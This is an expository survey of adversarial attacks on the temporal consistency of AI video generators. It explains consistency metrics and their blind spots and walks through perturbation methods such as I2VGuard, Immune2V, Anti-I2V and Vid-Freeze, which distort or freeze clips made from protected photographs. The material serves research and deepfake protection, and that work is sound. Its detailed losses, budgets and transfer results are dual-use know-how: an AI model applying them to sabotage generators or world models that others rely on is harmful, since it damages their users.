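# Attacks on the temporal consistency of generated video

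## How video models keep frames consistent and how consistency is measured

A video generator is a neural network that makes a clip from a written prompt, a photograph or both. Viewers judge both the individual frames and how well they fit together. Temporal consistency is the degree to which objects, background and motion continue plausibly from one frame to the next. If a dog walks past a fence, for example, it should still be the same dog two seconds later, the fence should stay where it was, and the dog's legs should move naturally.

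An attack on temporal consistency is a deliberate change to a generator or its input that breaks the continuity between frames or uses it to carry an error smoothly through the clip. Such an attack can be protective. For example, a faint pattern in a published photograph might keep strangers from animating it. The same weakness is a concern in world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change, because an agent may choose its next action based on the prediction.

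### From noise to a clip

Wan is a convenient example because it is open, popular and often used to test attacks. Its technical report, *Wan* (2025), presents versions with 1.3 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and describes the design as mainstream.

Video models first compress the video, because five seconds at modest resolution hold roughly a hundred million colour values, and processing them all directly would take too much computation. An encoder compresses the video in space and time into a much smaller set of numbers called latents, and a decoder turns latents back into pixels. Wan's video encoder is causal, meaning each latent depends only on current and earlier frames.

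The generator proper works on latents, and it learns by removing noise. *Scaling Zero-Shot Reference-to-Video Generation* (2025), which builds on Wan, gives the recipe. Training takes the latents z₀ of a real video and mixes them with random noise n:

z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·n

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean video and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network learns to predict the velocity, n − z₀, which is the direction and distance from video to noise. Suppose one number in a latent is 2 and its noise is −1. The velocity is then −3, and moving against it from t = 1 to t = 0 takes −1 back to 2. A generator starts from pure noise. Because real predictions are less exact, it takes many short steps and predicts a new velocity at each one, a process called denoising. The decoder then turns the finished latents into frames.

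Most of the consistency comes from attention, the central operation of the transformer network that does the denoising. The transformer divides the latents into small patches. For each patch, attention computes a weight for the other patches, including those from other moments in the clip, and mixes in their content according to those weights. The patch that will become the dog's ear in a late frame can therefore draw on the ear in an early one. This doesn't guarantee that the ear stays the same, because the network has only learned from real videos that ears tend to persist. *MEt3R* (Asim, Wewer and colleagues, 2025) describes the built-in tendency of such models towards a consistent 3D scene as weak to non-existent.

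An image-to-video model also has to match a photograph and usually a prompt. *Immune2V* (Long, Kara and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes by which the photograph enters Wan. In the first, which fixes the layout of the scene, the model places the photograph before a series of blank frames and passes the whole sequence through the video encoder. In the second, separate encoders summarise the meaning of the photograph and of the prompt, and every layer of the transformer adds both summaries to its computation. A prompt that fits the photograph therefore pulls the clip towards the photograph's content at every denoising step.

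### All at once or block by block

In the design described so far, the generator denoises all the frames together, and information flows both forwards and backwards in time. *Pathwise Test-Time Correction for Autoregressive Long Video Generation* (2026) attributes the coherence of these clips to this global view. The drawbacks are that the clip's length is fixed and that no part can be viewed until the whole clip is ready. *HiAR* (2026) includes models from OpenAI, Google, Kling and Runway in this group, and *Trajectory Forcing* (November 2026) still describes most video diffusion models as limited to a fixed window.

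An autoregressive video model makes the clip block by block and conditions each block on its history, the blocks before it. Shen, Cui and Yang (2026), in *BadWorld*, write the probability of a whole video as a product:

p(z₁, …, z_K | x, τ) = p(z₁ | x, τ₁) · p(z₂ | z₁, x, τ₂) · … · p(z_K | z₁, …, z_{K−1}, x, τ_K)

Here x is the starting image, z₁ to z_K are the blocks, and τ₁ to τ_K are control signals, such as camera movements entered by a user. Because the user can steer the video as it runs, this form is a natural fit for interactive world models. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* describes CausVid, which combines the two designs by using a whole-clip model as the teacher for an autoregressive model that predicts the next frame quickly.

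Block-by-block generation accumulates errors. In the common training set-up that *HiAR* describes, the history consists of real video, but in use it consists of the model's own slightly faulty output. *Video-Mirai* (2026) accordingly lists a growing risk of drift as a drawback of streaming.

### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model fail. For an image x, the attacker looks for a pattern δ and submits x + δ. The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much any one pixel value can change.

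Budgets in different papers can be compared only if the scale of the colour values is known. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 equals 8 levels on the more familiar scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel with a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a change few people would notice. Many networks instead use a scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide, so the same 8/255 allows a change of only 4 levels, from 116 to 124.

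To find a good pattern, attackers commonly use projected gradient descent (PGD). They first choose a loss, a number that expresses how well the attack is doing. The gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would help most. PGD moves each pixel a short step in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has left its budget, and repeats. With steps of 2 levels and a gradient that keeps pointing upwards, the red value above goes from 120 to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would reach 130, and the projection returns it to 128. Shen and colleagues write the update as

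δ_{k+1} = Π(δ_k − α · sign(∇L))

where α is the step size, ∇L the gradient and Π the projection. The minus sign belongs to an attacker who wants the loss to be small. One who wants it large adds the step instead.

Computing this gradient requires access to the model's internals, called white-box access. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs. A common workaround is to compute the perturbation on an open model and try it on the closed one, hoping it transfers.

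### Four kinds of failure

A generated clip can fail over time in several ways, and an attack may cause one without the others. Consistency may visibly break down between frames, so that a dog's head changes shape, a fence jumps or the picture flickers. Motion may freeze, so that the dog stands still although the prompt asked for a walk. Motion may also be smooth but wrong, with no flaw in any single transition, as when the dog glides backwards or turns left where the prompt said right. Finally, the clip may drift gradually, so that each frame closely resembles the one before, yet after a minute the dog is a different breed and the colours have become harsh.

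Shen and colleagues make a similar distinction, listing visual artifacts, temporal inconsistency, motion collapse and semantic drift as possible results of an attack. Their list has no separate entry for smooth but wrong motion. Of the four failures described above, this is also the hardest to score automatically, because most measures are based on inconsistencies between neighbouring frames, and smooth motion has none.

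### Similarity of frames, and why a frozen clip wins

The simplest measures compare frames through features. An image network turns each frame into a long list of numbers that describe its content, and the cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. *VBench* (2023), a widely used set of tests for video generators, builds its subject consistency score from features of a network called DINO, which respond to the identity of an individual animal or object as well as to its kind. For a clip of T frames with features d₁ to d_T, each scaled to length 1, the score is

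S = 1/(T − 1) · Σ ½ (d₁·d_t + d_{t−1}·d_t), summed from t = 2 to T

Every frame after the first gets the average of two similarities, one with the first frame and one with the frame just before it. Here is the score for five clips of four frames each, with invented similarities:

| Clip | Similarity to frame 1 (frames 2, 3, 4) | Similarity to previous frame (frames 2, 3, 4) | Score | Motion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
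| Dog frozen in place | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | no |
| Dog walks normally | 0.96, 0.92, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.94 | yes |
| The same walk played backwards | 0.96, 0.92, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.94 | yes |
| Head deforms in frame 3 only | 0.96, 0.60, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.77 | yes |
| Dog slowly becomes another dog | 0.98, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.95 | yes |

The deformed head lowers the score. However, the frozen clip gets a perfect score, the score does not distinguish a forward walk from a backward one, and the changing dog scores slightly higher than the healthy one because the clip is so short. In a longer clip, comparison with frame 1 would reveal the change, but the similarity between neighbouring frames would stay high throughout.

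*VBench* reports that some generators tend to produce static videos even when the prompt describes movement, which gives them an unfair advantage on its temporal scores. It therefore also measures dynamic degree, the share of a model's clips that are not static. For each clip, a program called RAFT estimates the optical flow, meaning how each pixel moves between two frames. The test averages the largest 5% of these movements, so that a small moving object still counts, and uses the result to class the clip as static or not. On prompts that called for movement, the early generator VideoCrafter scored 89.72% and LaVie 49.72%, so about half of LaVie's clips counted as static. Dynamic degree records only whether something moved, so a clip that shakes violently and loses all coherence can still count as non-static.

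The motion smoothness test removes every second frame, uses an interpolation network to reconstruct the missing frames from the rest, and compares the results with the originals. Jerky motion scores low because it is hard to reconstruct. A still image scores high because it is trivial to reconstruct, and a smooth walk in the wrong direction can score as high as one in the right direction.

*VBench++* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to image-to-video models and added scores that compare each frame with the input photograph. The measures agreed closely with people's choices between pairs of clips. Those clips came from ordinary use of the generators, so the agreement may not hold for clips that an attacker has manipulated. *Preserve, Reveal, Expand* (2026) still uses the measures of subject consistency, motion smoothness and dynamic degree to evaluate video editing.

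### Warping and 3D geometry

Feature similarity falls whenever a clip changes, even if the change is legitimate. Warping error is meant to allow for motion. It estimates the optical flow from one frame to the next, shifts the pixels of the first frame to match, and treats any remaining difference as inconsistency. A walking dog should therefore produce little error, but so should a face that stretches slowly enough for the estimated flow to track it.

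Asim and colleagues tested a version of this score and found that the blurry output of a 3D-based generator scored better than real footage. Reflections and brightness changes in real video worsen a score based on comparing pixels, while blur hides small mismatches.

MEt3R measures 3D consistency between two frames. The network DUSt3R first reconstructs a 3D scene from the frames without being given the camera positions. MEt3R then attaches DINO features to the 3D points, projects the features of both frames into the same view, and computes their cosine similarity wherever they overlap. The score is 1 minus the similarity averaged over both orders of the frames, so it ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Real footage scores slightly above 0 because the reconstruction has errors.

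On 100 scenes from a collection of property videos, with 48 frames per clip, Stable Video Diffusion scored better on MEt3R than two other open image-to-video models, Ruyi-Mini-7B and I2VGen-XL. It also made shorter and smoother camera movements than they did, so part of its lead may again come from moving less. MEt3R suits camera moves through still scenes much better than action, because it fits one rigid scene to both frames, and a person walking across the room would look like an error.

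### Fréchet Video Distance

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) scores a whole collection of videos, unlike the measures above, which score single clips or pairs of frames. *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018) introduced it to capture how a scene changes over time as well as how it looks. I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions, turns each real and generated video into features. FVD then compares the averages and spreads of the two sets of features, and a lower value means the generated set is statistically closer to the real one.

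Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) is poor at detecting temporal faults. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) distorted real videos to test frame quality and motion quality separately, and FVD rose only slightly under heavy temporal corruption. In a second experiment, careful selection from a pool of generated videos without any motion lowered FVD drastically, so frozen clips can score well on this metric too. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) traces the insensitivity to I3D, the network that supplies FVD's features, which respond more strongly to changes in appearance than to flicker. Features from another network, VideoMAE-v2, respond more strongly to flicker.

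*Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) found that FVD barely detects unrealistic repetition in long clips. *Beyond FVD* (Luo, Favero and colleagues, 2024) showed that FVD also needs many videos before its value settles, while the paper's alternative, JEDi, needed 16% as many. Attack studies often have few clips because each perturbation takes a lot of computation, and an FVD from a small sample is weak evidence.

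### Attacks on video classifiers

An attacker can optimise any score that a computer can calculate. The idea of attacking the similarity between neighbouring frames comes from work on video classifiers, which are networks that name the action in a clip. In *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2023) noticed that neighbouring frames of real videos have very similar features, and tried to make those features differ. Using only still photographs and an image network, they computed a single 32-frame perturbation that can be added to any video. They minimised the sum of two similarities, one between an original image and its perturbed version, and the other between perturbed frames one or two places apart. The perturbation budget was 16/255.

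The perturbation transferred to six video classifiers that were not used to create it. On UCF-101, where the classifiers labelled 90.4% of clean clips correctly, it caused errors in 51.96% of cases, compared with 30.48% for an image-based baseline without the temporal term. On the larger Kinetics-400, the figures were 79.31% and 65.90%, but the classifiers were only 71.4% accurate on clean clips. The baseline also lacked the random noise added during optimisation, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the temporal term. In a further test with equal computation, comparing neighbouring frames helped significantly more than adding more random noise, which supports the use of the temporal term.

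In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to video foundation models, large general-purpose networks that other developers adapt to their own tasks. Their temporal loss, which they describe as penalising similarity, is the average of 1 − cos(z_t, z_{t+1}), where z_t holds the features of perturbed frame t. Neighbouring frames with a similarity of 0.96 give a loss of 0.04, and those with a similarity of 0.60 give 0.40. The attack maximises its loss by adding the gradient step, so the printed sign fits the aim of making neighbouring frames less similar. Standard training software minimises by default, which would pull the frames together, so anyone using the formula there has to flip its sign.

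The temporal term added little to this attack. The models had to find actions in long videos, and they scored about 50% on clean input. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the basic attack cut this to 10.98%. Adding the temporal term lowered it to 9.90%, while adding instead a term that contrasts clean with perturbed frames lowered it to 4.00%. Using both terms lowered it to 3.32%. With a stronger optimiser, adding the temporal term last lowered the score from 1.42% to 1.23%, which is less than the variation Lu and colleagues saw between random seeds.

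In both studies, the attacker could alter every frame of a finished video and only had to make the network give a wrong answer. An attacker trying to disrupt an image-to-video model usually controls just one photograph, and Long and colleagues found that ordinary noise in that photograph fades from the later frames.

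## Image perturbations that make a generated video fall apart

A stranger can download a portrait posted online and use it with a text prompt to generate a video of the person doing things they never did. Image protection is meant to make this harder. Before posting the photograph, its owner adds an adversarial perturbation, ideally too faint to notice, so that any video generated from it looks wrong. The owner doesn't know which model or prompt the stranger will use, but can compute the perturbation on an open model.

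Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anti-Prompt* that a single obvious error can make a fake unconvincing, so the protection doesn't have to ruin the whole clip.

### Three attacks in one pattern

*I2VGuard* (Gui, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines three attacks on different parts of the generator. The spatial attack moves the encoder's latents for the photograph towards those of a low-quality target. The temporal attack pushes the weights in temporal attention, the layers that mix information between moments of the clip, away from those that the clean photograph produces. The diffusion attack acts on the denoiser's predictions. Gui and colleagues first generate a normal video from the clean photograph, add noise to the video's latents and have the model denoise them with the altered photograph as a guide. A contrastive loss, which rewards closeness to one example and distance from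 another, then steers the predicted frames away from the normal video.

On Stable Video Diffusion, average subject consistency fell from 95.86% for clean photographs to 91.57% for protected ones, and motion smoothness fell from 97.90% to 97.18%. On CogVideoX, a newer transformer-based model, subject consistency fell from 97.02% to 93.50% and motion smoothness from 99.19% to 97.97%. The perturbation budget was 0.03, or about 8 of 255 levels if colour values run from 0 to 1. The drops in subject consistency were about as large as the variation between protected clips, roughly 4 points.

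The supplement to *I2VGuard* gives subject consistency scores for Stable Video Diffusion with one attack left out at a time. The score was 93.43% without the diffusion attack, 93.74% without the temporal attack, and 94.72% without the spatial attack. The last is hardly lower than the 94.93% for photographs with plain random noise, so the spatial attack, which targets the encoder, seems to matter most. The temporal attack's effect is harder to measure. It visibly blurred a dog's head in one example, but according to the supplement, scores can stay fairly high when motion becomes unnatural.

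These averages exclude clips with extremely high consistency and smoothness, which Gui and colleagues regarded as static. But in one of their own failure cases, the protected photograph produced a clip that barely moves, while the clean photograph produced a clip of a woman dropping a cup. The averages may therefore miss some of the protection's effect. Other methods, such as *Vid-Freeze* (2025), freeze the clip on purpose.

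### Why noise in a photograph fades

The supplement's explanation for the weak result without the spatial attack is that the encoder filters out some of the noise. Long and colleagues examined this in Wan 2.1, where blank frames follow the photograph into the encoder. They split the encoded sequence into slices, each covering a short stretch of time, and considered a standard attack that tries to make the photograph's latents resemble those of a different target image. For slice t, the deviation is

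d_t = ‖z_t^target − z_t^clean‖₂

where z_t^clean is the latent from the original photograph and z_t^target the latent from the target image. In the standard attack, blank frames follow the target image too, so the two sequences differ only in their first frame. Later latents mostly encode blank frames, and the deviation shrinks steadily from slice to slice.

The gradient also shrinks for later slices. Long and colleagues measured how strongly each slice's deviation responds to changes in the photograph, and found that the later slices barely respond. If the deviations in four slices are 10, 2, 0.5 and 0.1, the first slice accounts for almost 80% of the total, so PGD optimizes the pattern almost entirely for that slice. The pattern damages the opening of the clip, but the original content soon returns.

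### How a matching prompt repairs the clip

A prompt that fits the photograph can also undo the damage, because it keeps steering the clip towards the photograph's content. If the prompt and the image conflict, the conflict grows from one transformer layer to the next.

To observe this, Long and colleagues decoded the model's estimate of the finished clip into pixels at each denoising step. They then measured its distance from the estimate in a reference run, which used a clean photograph and a matching prompt, as 1 minus the cosine similarity of DINO features. A positive slope in this distance means the run moves away from the reference as denoising proceeds, and a negative slope means it moves toward it.

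Pairing a clean photograph of a swan with a prompt about a dragon gave a slope of 0.386 × 10⁻², and the clip did not clearly resemble either animal. With a matching prompt and a perturbation aimed only at the encoder, the slope was −1.002 × 10⁻², so the prompt quickly brought the clip back towards normal. With Long and colleagues' full method, the slope was −0.688 × 10⁻², so the clip still recovered, but about a third more slowly. The slopes measure only the rate of recovery, so two runs with different slopes could end equally far from the reference.

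### A target for every moment

To counter the fading, Long and colleagues repeat the target image in every frame instead of following it with blanks. Their time-balanced loss adds up the distances in all the slices:

L_ST = Σ_t ‖z_t^adv − z_t^target‖₂

Here z_t^adv comes from the altered photograph, still followed by blank frames. Because the target now has content at every moment, the later slices are far from it and contribute a useful gradient.

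To counter the prompt, the attack makes the altered photograph act like a mismatched prompt. It first runs the model on the clean photograph with an unrelated prompt, for instance about a huge firework, and saves the noisy latents along the way. During optimisation, it picks one of these latents at random and passes it through the first three transformer layers twice, once with the altered photograph and a matching prompt, and once with the clean photograph and the unrelated prompt. The loss is the difference between the two outputs. As it shrinks, the altered photograph pushes these layers towards the broken clip that the unrelated prompt produces, even when the prompt is sensible.

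The tests used 50 images, mostly first frames from a public video collection, and clips of 17 frames. Computing each pattern took 500 PGD steps and about 25 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The budget was 32/255, on a scale that Long and colleagues do not state. Their main baseline was PhotoGuard, an earlier method for protecting photographs from editing, which they adapted to video. Lower scores mean more disruption:

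| Treatment of the photograph | Resemblance of clip to photograph | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.97 | 95.88 | 96.26 |
| Random noise | 81.15 | 95.49 | 96.58 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 73.36 | 93.63 | 95.44 |
| PhotoGuard, denoising version | 84.23 | 95.12 | 96.50 |
| Time-balanced loss only | 75.86 | 92.12 | 94.04 |
| Mismatched-prompt loss only | 82.34 | 93.68 | 94.27 |
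| Both losses | 73.58 | 91.71 | 93.42 |

The encoder version of PhotoGuard and the time-balanced loss attack the same encoder with the same target image. They differ mainly in whether blanks or copies follow that image, and using copies lowered subject consistency by a further 1.5 points. This fairly directly supports the explanation of fading. The evidence that a matching prompt undoes encoder attacks is weaker, because the time-balanced loss alone produced about 90% of the full method's drop in subject consistency. The denoising version of PhotoGuard was a weak baseline, because memory limits forced Long and colleagues to compute its pattern for a single frame.

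They also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can process video, to pick the worse of two clips for 30 of the images. It rated the subject less consistent in their clips in 86.7% of comparisons with clean clips, but in only 56.7% (17 of 30) of comparisons with clips from PhotoGuard's encoder version. It rated their clips worse on motion in 70% of the PhotoGuard comparisons. The first-frame results make sense only if they count how often the frame from their clip looked less distorted. If so, that frame looked more distorted than the clean one in all 30 cases, so the perturbation is probably visible.

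Smaller perturbation budgets had much less effect. At 8/255, the clips' resemblance to the photograph was 84.41, almost the same as without protection, and at 16/255 it was 83.63. At 64/255 the clips deteriorated further, but the photograph itself had noticeable artifacts.

### Changing colours and deep layers

A better form of perturbation can also improve protection. In *Anti-I2V*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) convert the photograph to a colour space that separates lightness from colour, and alter only the green–red and blue–yellow values. They then break the image into waves of different widths and alter the broad ones, which carry most of the visible structure. The idea is that a denoiser removes fine pixel noise more easily than changes to colour and broad structure. The total change to any pixel value stays within 16/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

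Vu and colleagues also looked for the denoiser layers in which recognisable content appears. Clear shapes emerged after the 27th layer in CogVideoX and after the 19th in Open-Sora, another open transformer-based model. The third layer of both models held almost no recognisable content, so one part of their loss makes features in the last three layers resemble those in the third. Another part pulls features in many layers of both the encoder and the denoiser towards those of an unrelated image.

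The main test used 1,000 people's faces and 5,000 generated clips per method. A face-recognition network scored how closely the generated face matched the real one. On CogVideoX, protection lowered this score from 0.721 to 0.448, while the best competing method lowered it to 0.554. On Open-Sora, the score fell from 0.598 to 0.461, compared with 0.493 for the best competing method. The older DynamiCrafter was far more vulnerable, and its score fell from 0.528 to 0.151. The competing methods were mostly designed for still images, because Vu and colleagues left out *I2VGuard* and *Vid-Freeze*, citing hardware demands and missing public code.

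On the two transformer-based models, the method of Vu and colleagues beat its competitors mainly at hiding identity. On CogVideoX, it lowered an automatic rating of overall video quality from 0.802 to 0.532, only slightly further than the best competitor's 0.543. On Open-Sora, one competitor lowered the rating slightly more than their method did. None of their scores directly compares neighbouring frames, so their claim to disrupt temporal coherence rests on the overall video rating and on example clips. Their evidence that the person becomes harder to recognise is much stronger.

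The ablation used a smaller set of 200 photographs. With the basic denoising loss alone, changing colours and broad waves gave the same face score as changing pixels directly, 0.582, but lowered the video rating from 0.692 to 0.610. The face score fell to 0.535 when the loss on the last three layers was added, to 0.493 when the pull towards an unrelated image inside the denoiser was added instead, and to 0.462 with the full loss.

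Patterns computed on CogVideoX also worked on a newer model, Wan 2.2, where they lowered the face score from 0.672 to 0.439. The best competing method lowered it to 0.538 and was practically tied on video quality. Purification, which redraws a photograph to remove adversarial noise, undid part of the damage. The purifier GrIDPure raised the video rating from 0.56 to 0.68, but the face score only from 0.46 to 0.49.

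### Weakening the influence of text

Song and colleagues' attack builds on what they saw when they left the prompt empty in CogVideoX, LTX-Video and Wan during ordinary generation. The clips lost the requested action, but subjects also changed shape and the frames no longer fitted together. This agrees with Long and colleagues' finding that a matching prompt stabilises a clip. Song and colleagues try to make the model behave as if it had hardly any prompt, whereas Long and colleagues make the photograph act like a wrong prompt.

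The method depends on the model's design. In CogVideoX, each patch of the video divides its attention between the text, the photograph and the rest of the video. The softmax function converts a score for each into shares that add up to 1. One part of the loss lowers the text scores, and another raises the visual ones. For example, if all three scores start equal, lowering the text's score by 1 and raising the other two by 0.5 each cuts the text's share from a third to about 10%. In LTX-Video, text enters through a separate term that the model adds to the visual features, so the loss shrinks that term and enlarges the visual one. For both models, a further part of the loss attacks the encoder by moving the photograph's latents towards those of a black image.

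Song and colleagues tested 355 photographs with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared their method with their own reproduction of I2VGuard. On CogVideoX, subject consistency was 95.06% for clean photographs, 93.32% for the reproduction and 87.54% for their method. On LTX-Video, the gap between the two methods was much smaller, with 90.25% for the reproduction and 89.36% for their method, compared with 95.09% for clean photographs.

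A video-reading language model also listed the visible faults in each clip and then scored it from 1 to 5, with lower scores for worse failures. On CogVideoX, the average scores were 4.58 for clean photographs, 3.92 for the reproduction and 3.25 for the new method. With prompts not used to compute the patterns, the new method scored 2.99 and clean photographs 4.38. Thirty people from the computer vision community also compared sets of three clips and picked the new method's clip as the worst 79.1% of the time, the reproduction's 10.9% and the clean one 10.0%.

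The ablation raises doubts about whether reduced attention to text causes the failures. On CogVideoX, the encoder attack alone gave an average score of 4.11. Adding the loss that lowers attention to text reduced the score to 3.92, while adding the loss that raises visual attention instead reduced it to 3.59. The visual loss reduces the text's share of attention, but it also distorts how the video's patches attend to each other, which could damage the clip by itself.

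Patterns computed on CogVideoX worked nearly as well on LTX-Video as patterns computed on LTX-Video, with average scores of 3.25 and 3.12 respectively. Patterns computed on LTX-Video lowered the score on CogVideoX only from 4.58 to 4.15. They mostly added visual artifacts, and the score for preserving the subject was 4.84, compared with 4.86 for clean photographs.

JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploaded images, removed most of the method's lead. After compression at quality 60, the method's average on CogVideoX rose from 3.25 to 4.01, almost level with the reproduction's 4.03. Protection was also weaker when the prompt specified little movement, because those clips stay close to the photograph anyway.

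| Method | Part of the generator it acts on | Budget | Subject consistency, clean → protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gui and colleagues | Encoder, temporal attention, denoiser's predicted frames | 0.03 | 95.86 → 91.57 (Stable Video Diffusion) |
| Long and colleagues | Encoder at every moment, first three layers of the denoiser | 32/255 | 95.88 → 91.71 (Wan 2.1) |
| Vu and colleagues | Hidden layers of the encoder and denoiser | 16/255 | Not measured |
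| Song and colleagues | Encoder, balance of text and visual features in the denoiser | 8/255 | 95.06 → 87.54 (CogVideoX) |

The drops cannot be used to rank the methods, because the models, photographs and budgets differ. A consistency score of 92% does not prove that a clip is ruined, since fast but normal movement can also lower the score.

### What later frames read from the photograph

Several papers from late 2026 object that a clip can look damaged and still show a recognisable person. Li, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *LETHE*, show examples from Wan 2.1 in which earlier methods, at a budget of 16/255, cause only local artifacts or mild changes. They therefore studied how later frames obtain the person's appearance. In attention, each patch of the photograph supplies a value, a list of numbers that describes its appearance. A patch in a later frame reads a weighted average of these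 values, with weights that add up to 1. Such an average can never lie outside the range of the values themselves. If R is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the values, then the M readings o₁ to o_M, with average ō, satisfy

(1/M) · Σ ‖o_m − ō‖² ≤ R²

If all the values were the same, every patch would receive the same information, and a face could not differ from the wall behind it. Li and colleagues tested this by moving the values towards their common centre directly inside the model. A contraction of 20% produced visible faults in the face, and 30% reduced the clip largely to blocks of colour. A perturbation can cause this contraction only by changing the photograph, so their method combines a loss that makes the values more alike with one that draws later frames' attention towards them.

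*I2V-DETACH* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite with attention. Its loss weakens the later frames' attention to the photograph and strengthens their attention to each other, so the model invents more of the content. The two approaches are compatible in principle, because attention to the photograph helps the protector if the photograph's values carry little information but helps the forger if they are intact.

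*PhaseBreak* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) targets the order of events. It swaps some of the denoiser's features for a clean clip between nearby moments, then computes a perturbation that makes the protected clip's features match the shuffled sequence. The features keep their average and overall strength but change at the wrong times. On Stable Video Diffusion and DynamiCrafter, this made motion vary more over short intervals and become less regular.

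Most protections take minutes to compute for each photograph, whereas *I2VShield* (2026) trains a network to produce the perturbation in a single pass. Protection can also spoil animations that the owner would welcome, so *HARU* (2026) optimises the perturbation against a set of predefined harmful concepts. Across two image-to-video models, it cut the rate of harmful videos by 30.0 percentage points, while success at following harmless instructions fell by 2.8 points.

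## Perturbations that stop motion

The protections described so far are meant to make a clip look wrong. A protector can also leave the picture intact and remove the movement, so that a stranger who asks for a running dog gets several seconds of the original photograph.

Temporal consistency requires consecutive frames to agree and motion to continue plausibly. A still clip can fail the second requirement even though no two frames conflict. If a clip is generated from a photograph of a dog in mid-leap, for example, the dog should land rather than hang in the air for three seconds.

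In *Vid-Freeze*, Chowdhury, Bala and colleagues at Samsung argue for freezing a clip rather than breaking it, because viewers of a broken clip may still recognise the person and follow the action that the forger wanted. An attacker who can tamper with other people's prompts, for instance through an autocomplete tool, could also suppress motion to make a video service useless for anything that moves. Shen and colleagues include a motion-suppressing objective in their attacks on interactive world models.

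### Making every frame copy the first

The weights of temporal attention form a matrix A with one row and one column per frame. The number in row i and column j is the share of frame i's information that comes from frame j, so each row adds up to 1. Stable Video Diffusion computes such a matrix for each position in the picture, in layers that deal only with time.

Features in the denoiser's early layers resemble its noisy input, while those in later layers are closer to its prediction. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore expected that if the later layers drew only on the first frame, the predictions for all frames would converge on it. They tested this by setting the later layers' temporal attention weights to 1 for the first frame and 0 for the others. The resulting clips were still or nearly still.

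A protector can change only the photograph, so the attack uses PGD to find a pattern that produces similar weights. On Stable Video Diffusion, it minimises

L_freeze = average over layers of ‖A − A_target‖²

where A_target has ones in its first column and zeros elsewhere. During optimisation, the attack varies the frame rate and the model's setting for motion strength, because the protector can't know which values the stranger will choose. This matters a great deal. Without the variation, average optical flow was 1.81, compared with 0.168 in the main test. The pattern also worked best when Chowdhury and colleagues computed it on roughly the first 10 of 25 denoising steps, where the predictions still have clear structure.

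CogVideoX uses a single attention operation for all patches of all frames, and the first-frame target worked less well there. The attack instead minimises the sum of the squared attention weights. Each row of weights must add up to 1, so the sum is smaller when the weights are more even. For example, weights of 1, 0 and 0 give 1, while three weights of ⅓ give ⅓. The loss therefore encourages an even spread without targeting any frame, but in practice attention moved towards the first frame.

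For each model, Chowdhury and colleagues selected 100 photographs that normally produced coherent clips with natural motion, which keeps naturally still clips from counting as successes. The budget was 16 of 255 levels. They compared their method with their own reproduction of I2VGuard, because the official code was unavailable:

| Model and treatment | Average optical flow | Subject consistency | Human rating of protection (0–5) |
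| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CogVideoX, clean | 0.647 | 0.990 | – |
| CogVideoX, I2VGuard reproduction | 2.480 | 0.961 | 2.9 |
| CogVideoX, Vid-Freeze | 0.050 | 0.989 | 4.9 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, clean | 4.096 | 0.980 | – |
| Stable Video Diffusion, I2VGuard reproduction | 2.246 | 0.974 | 3.4 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, Vid-Freeze | 0.168 | 0.990 | 4.5 |

Vid-Freeze removed 92% of the flow on CogVideoX and 96% on Stable Video Diffusion. The Stable Video Diffusion result is more impressive because that model moves the camera as well as the subject, while clean CogVideoX clips moved little. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, the subject and camera stay still on Stable Video Diffusion, and some of the remaining flow comes from flickering brightness. On CogVideoX, the I2VGuard reproduction nearly quadrupled the flow, presumably because distortions that change from frame to frame also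 register as movement.

A much smaller budget of four levels was also enough to freeze CogVideoX, and some photographs needed only two. Stable Video Diffusion needed eight, which Chowdhury and colleagues attribute to the noise the model adds to the photograph before using it. Protection on CogVideoX survived JPEG compression down to quality 65, but on Stable Video Diffusion it became unreliable below 85.

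Both models are fairly old, and the protector needs white-box access to compute the pattern. The computation also takes so much memory that, even with 80 GB, Chowdhury and colleagues could optimise over at most 9 frames on CogVideoX and 16 on Stable Video Diffusion.

### Temporal rank collapse

*MEDUSA* (Yu, Zha and colleagues, 2026) starts from a more general description of attention in a still clip, called temporal rank collapse. A matrix has rank one when all its rows are multiples of a single row. Since every row of an attention matrix adds up to 1, the rows of a rank-one attention matrix must be identical, and every frame receives the same mixture of information.

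Suppose a clip has three frames, and the information in question is a dog's horizontal position, which is 10 in the first frame, 20 in the second and 30 in the third:

| Receiving frame | Normal weights on frames 1, 2, 3 | Mixture received | Rank-one weights on frames 1, 2, 3 | Mixture received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 12.5 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 20 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 15 |
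| 3 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | 27.5 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 15 |

With the normal weights, each frame draws mostly on itself and its neighbours, and the dog moves forward. With the rank-one weights, all three frames receive 15, so this layer adds nothing to distinguish them. The frames may still differ slightly, because each layer adds the mixture to the frame's existing features.

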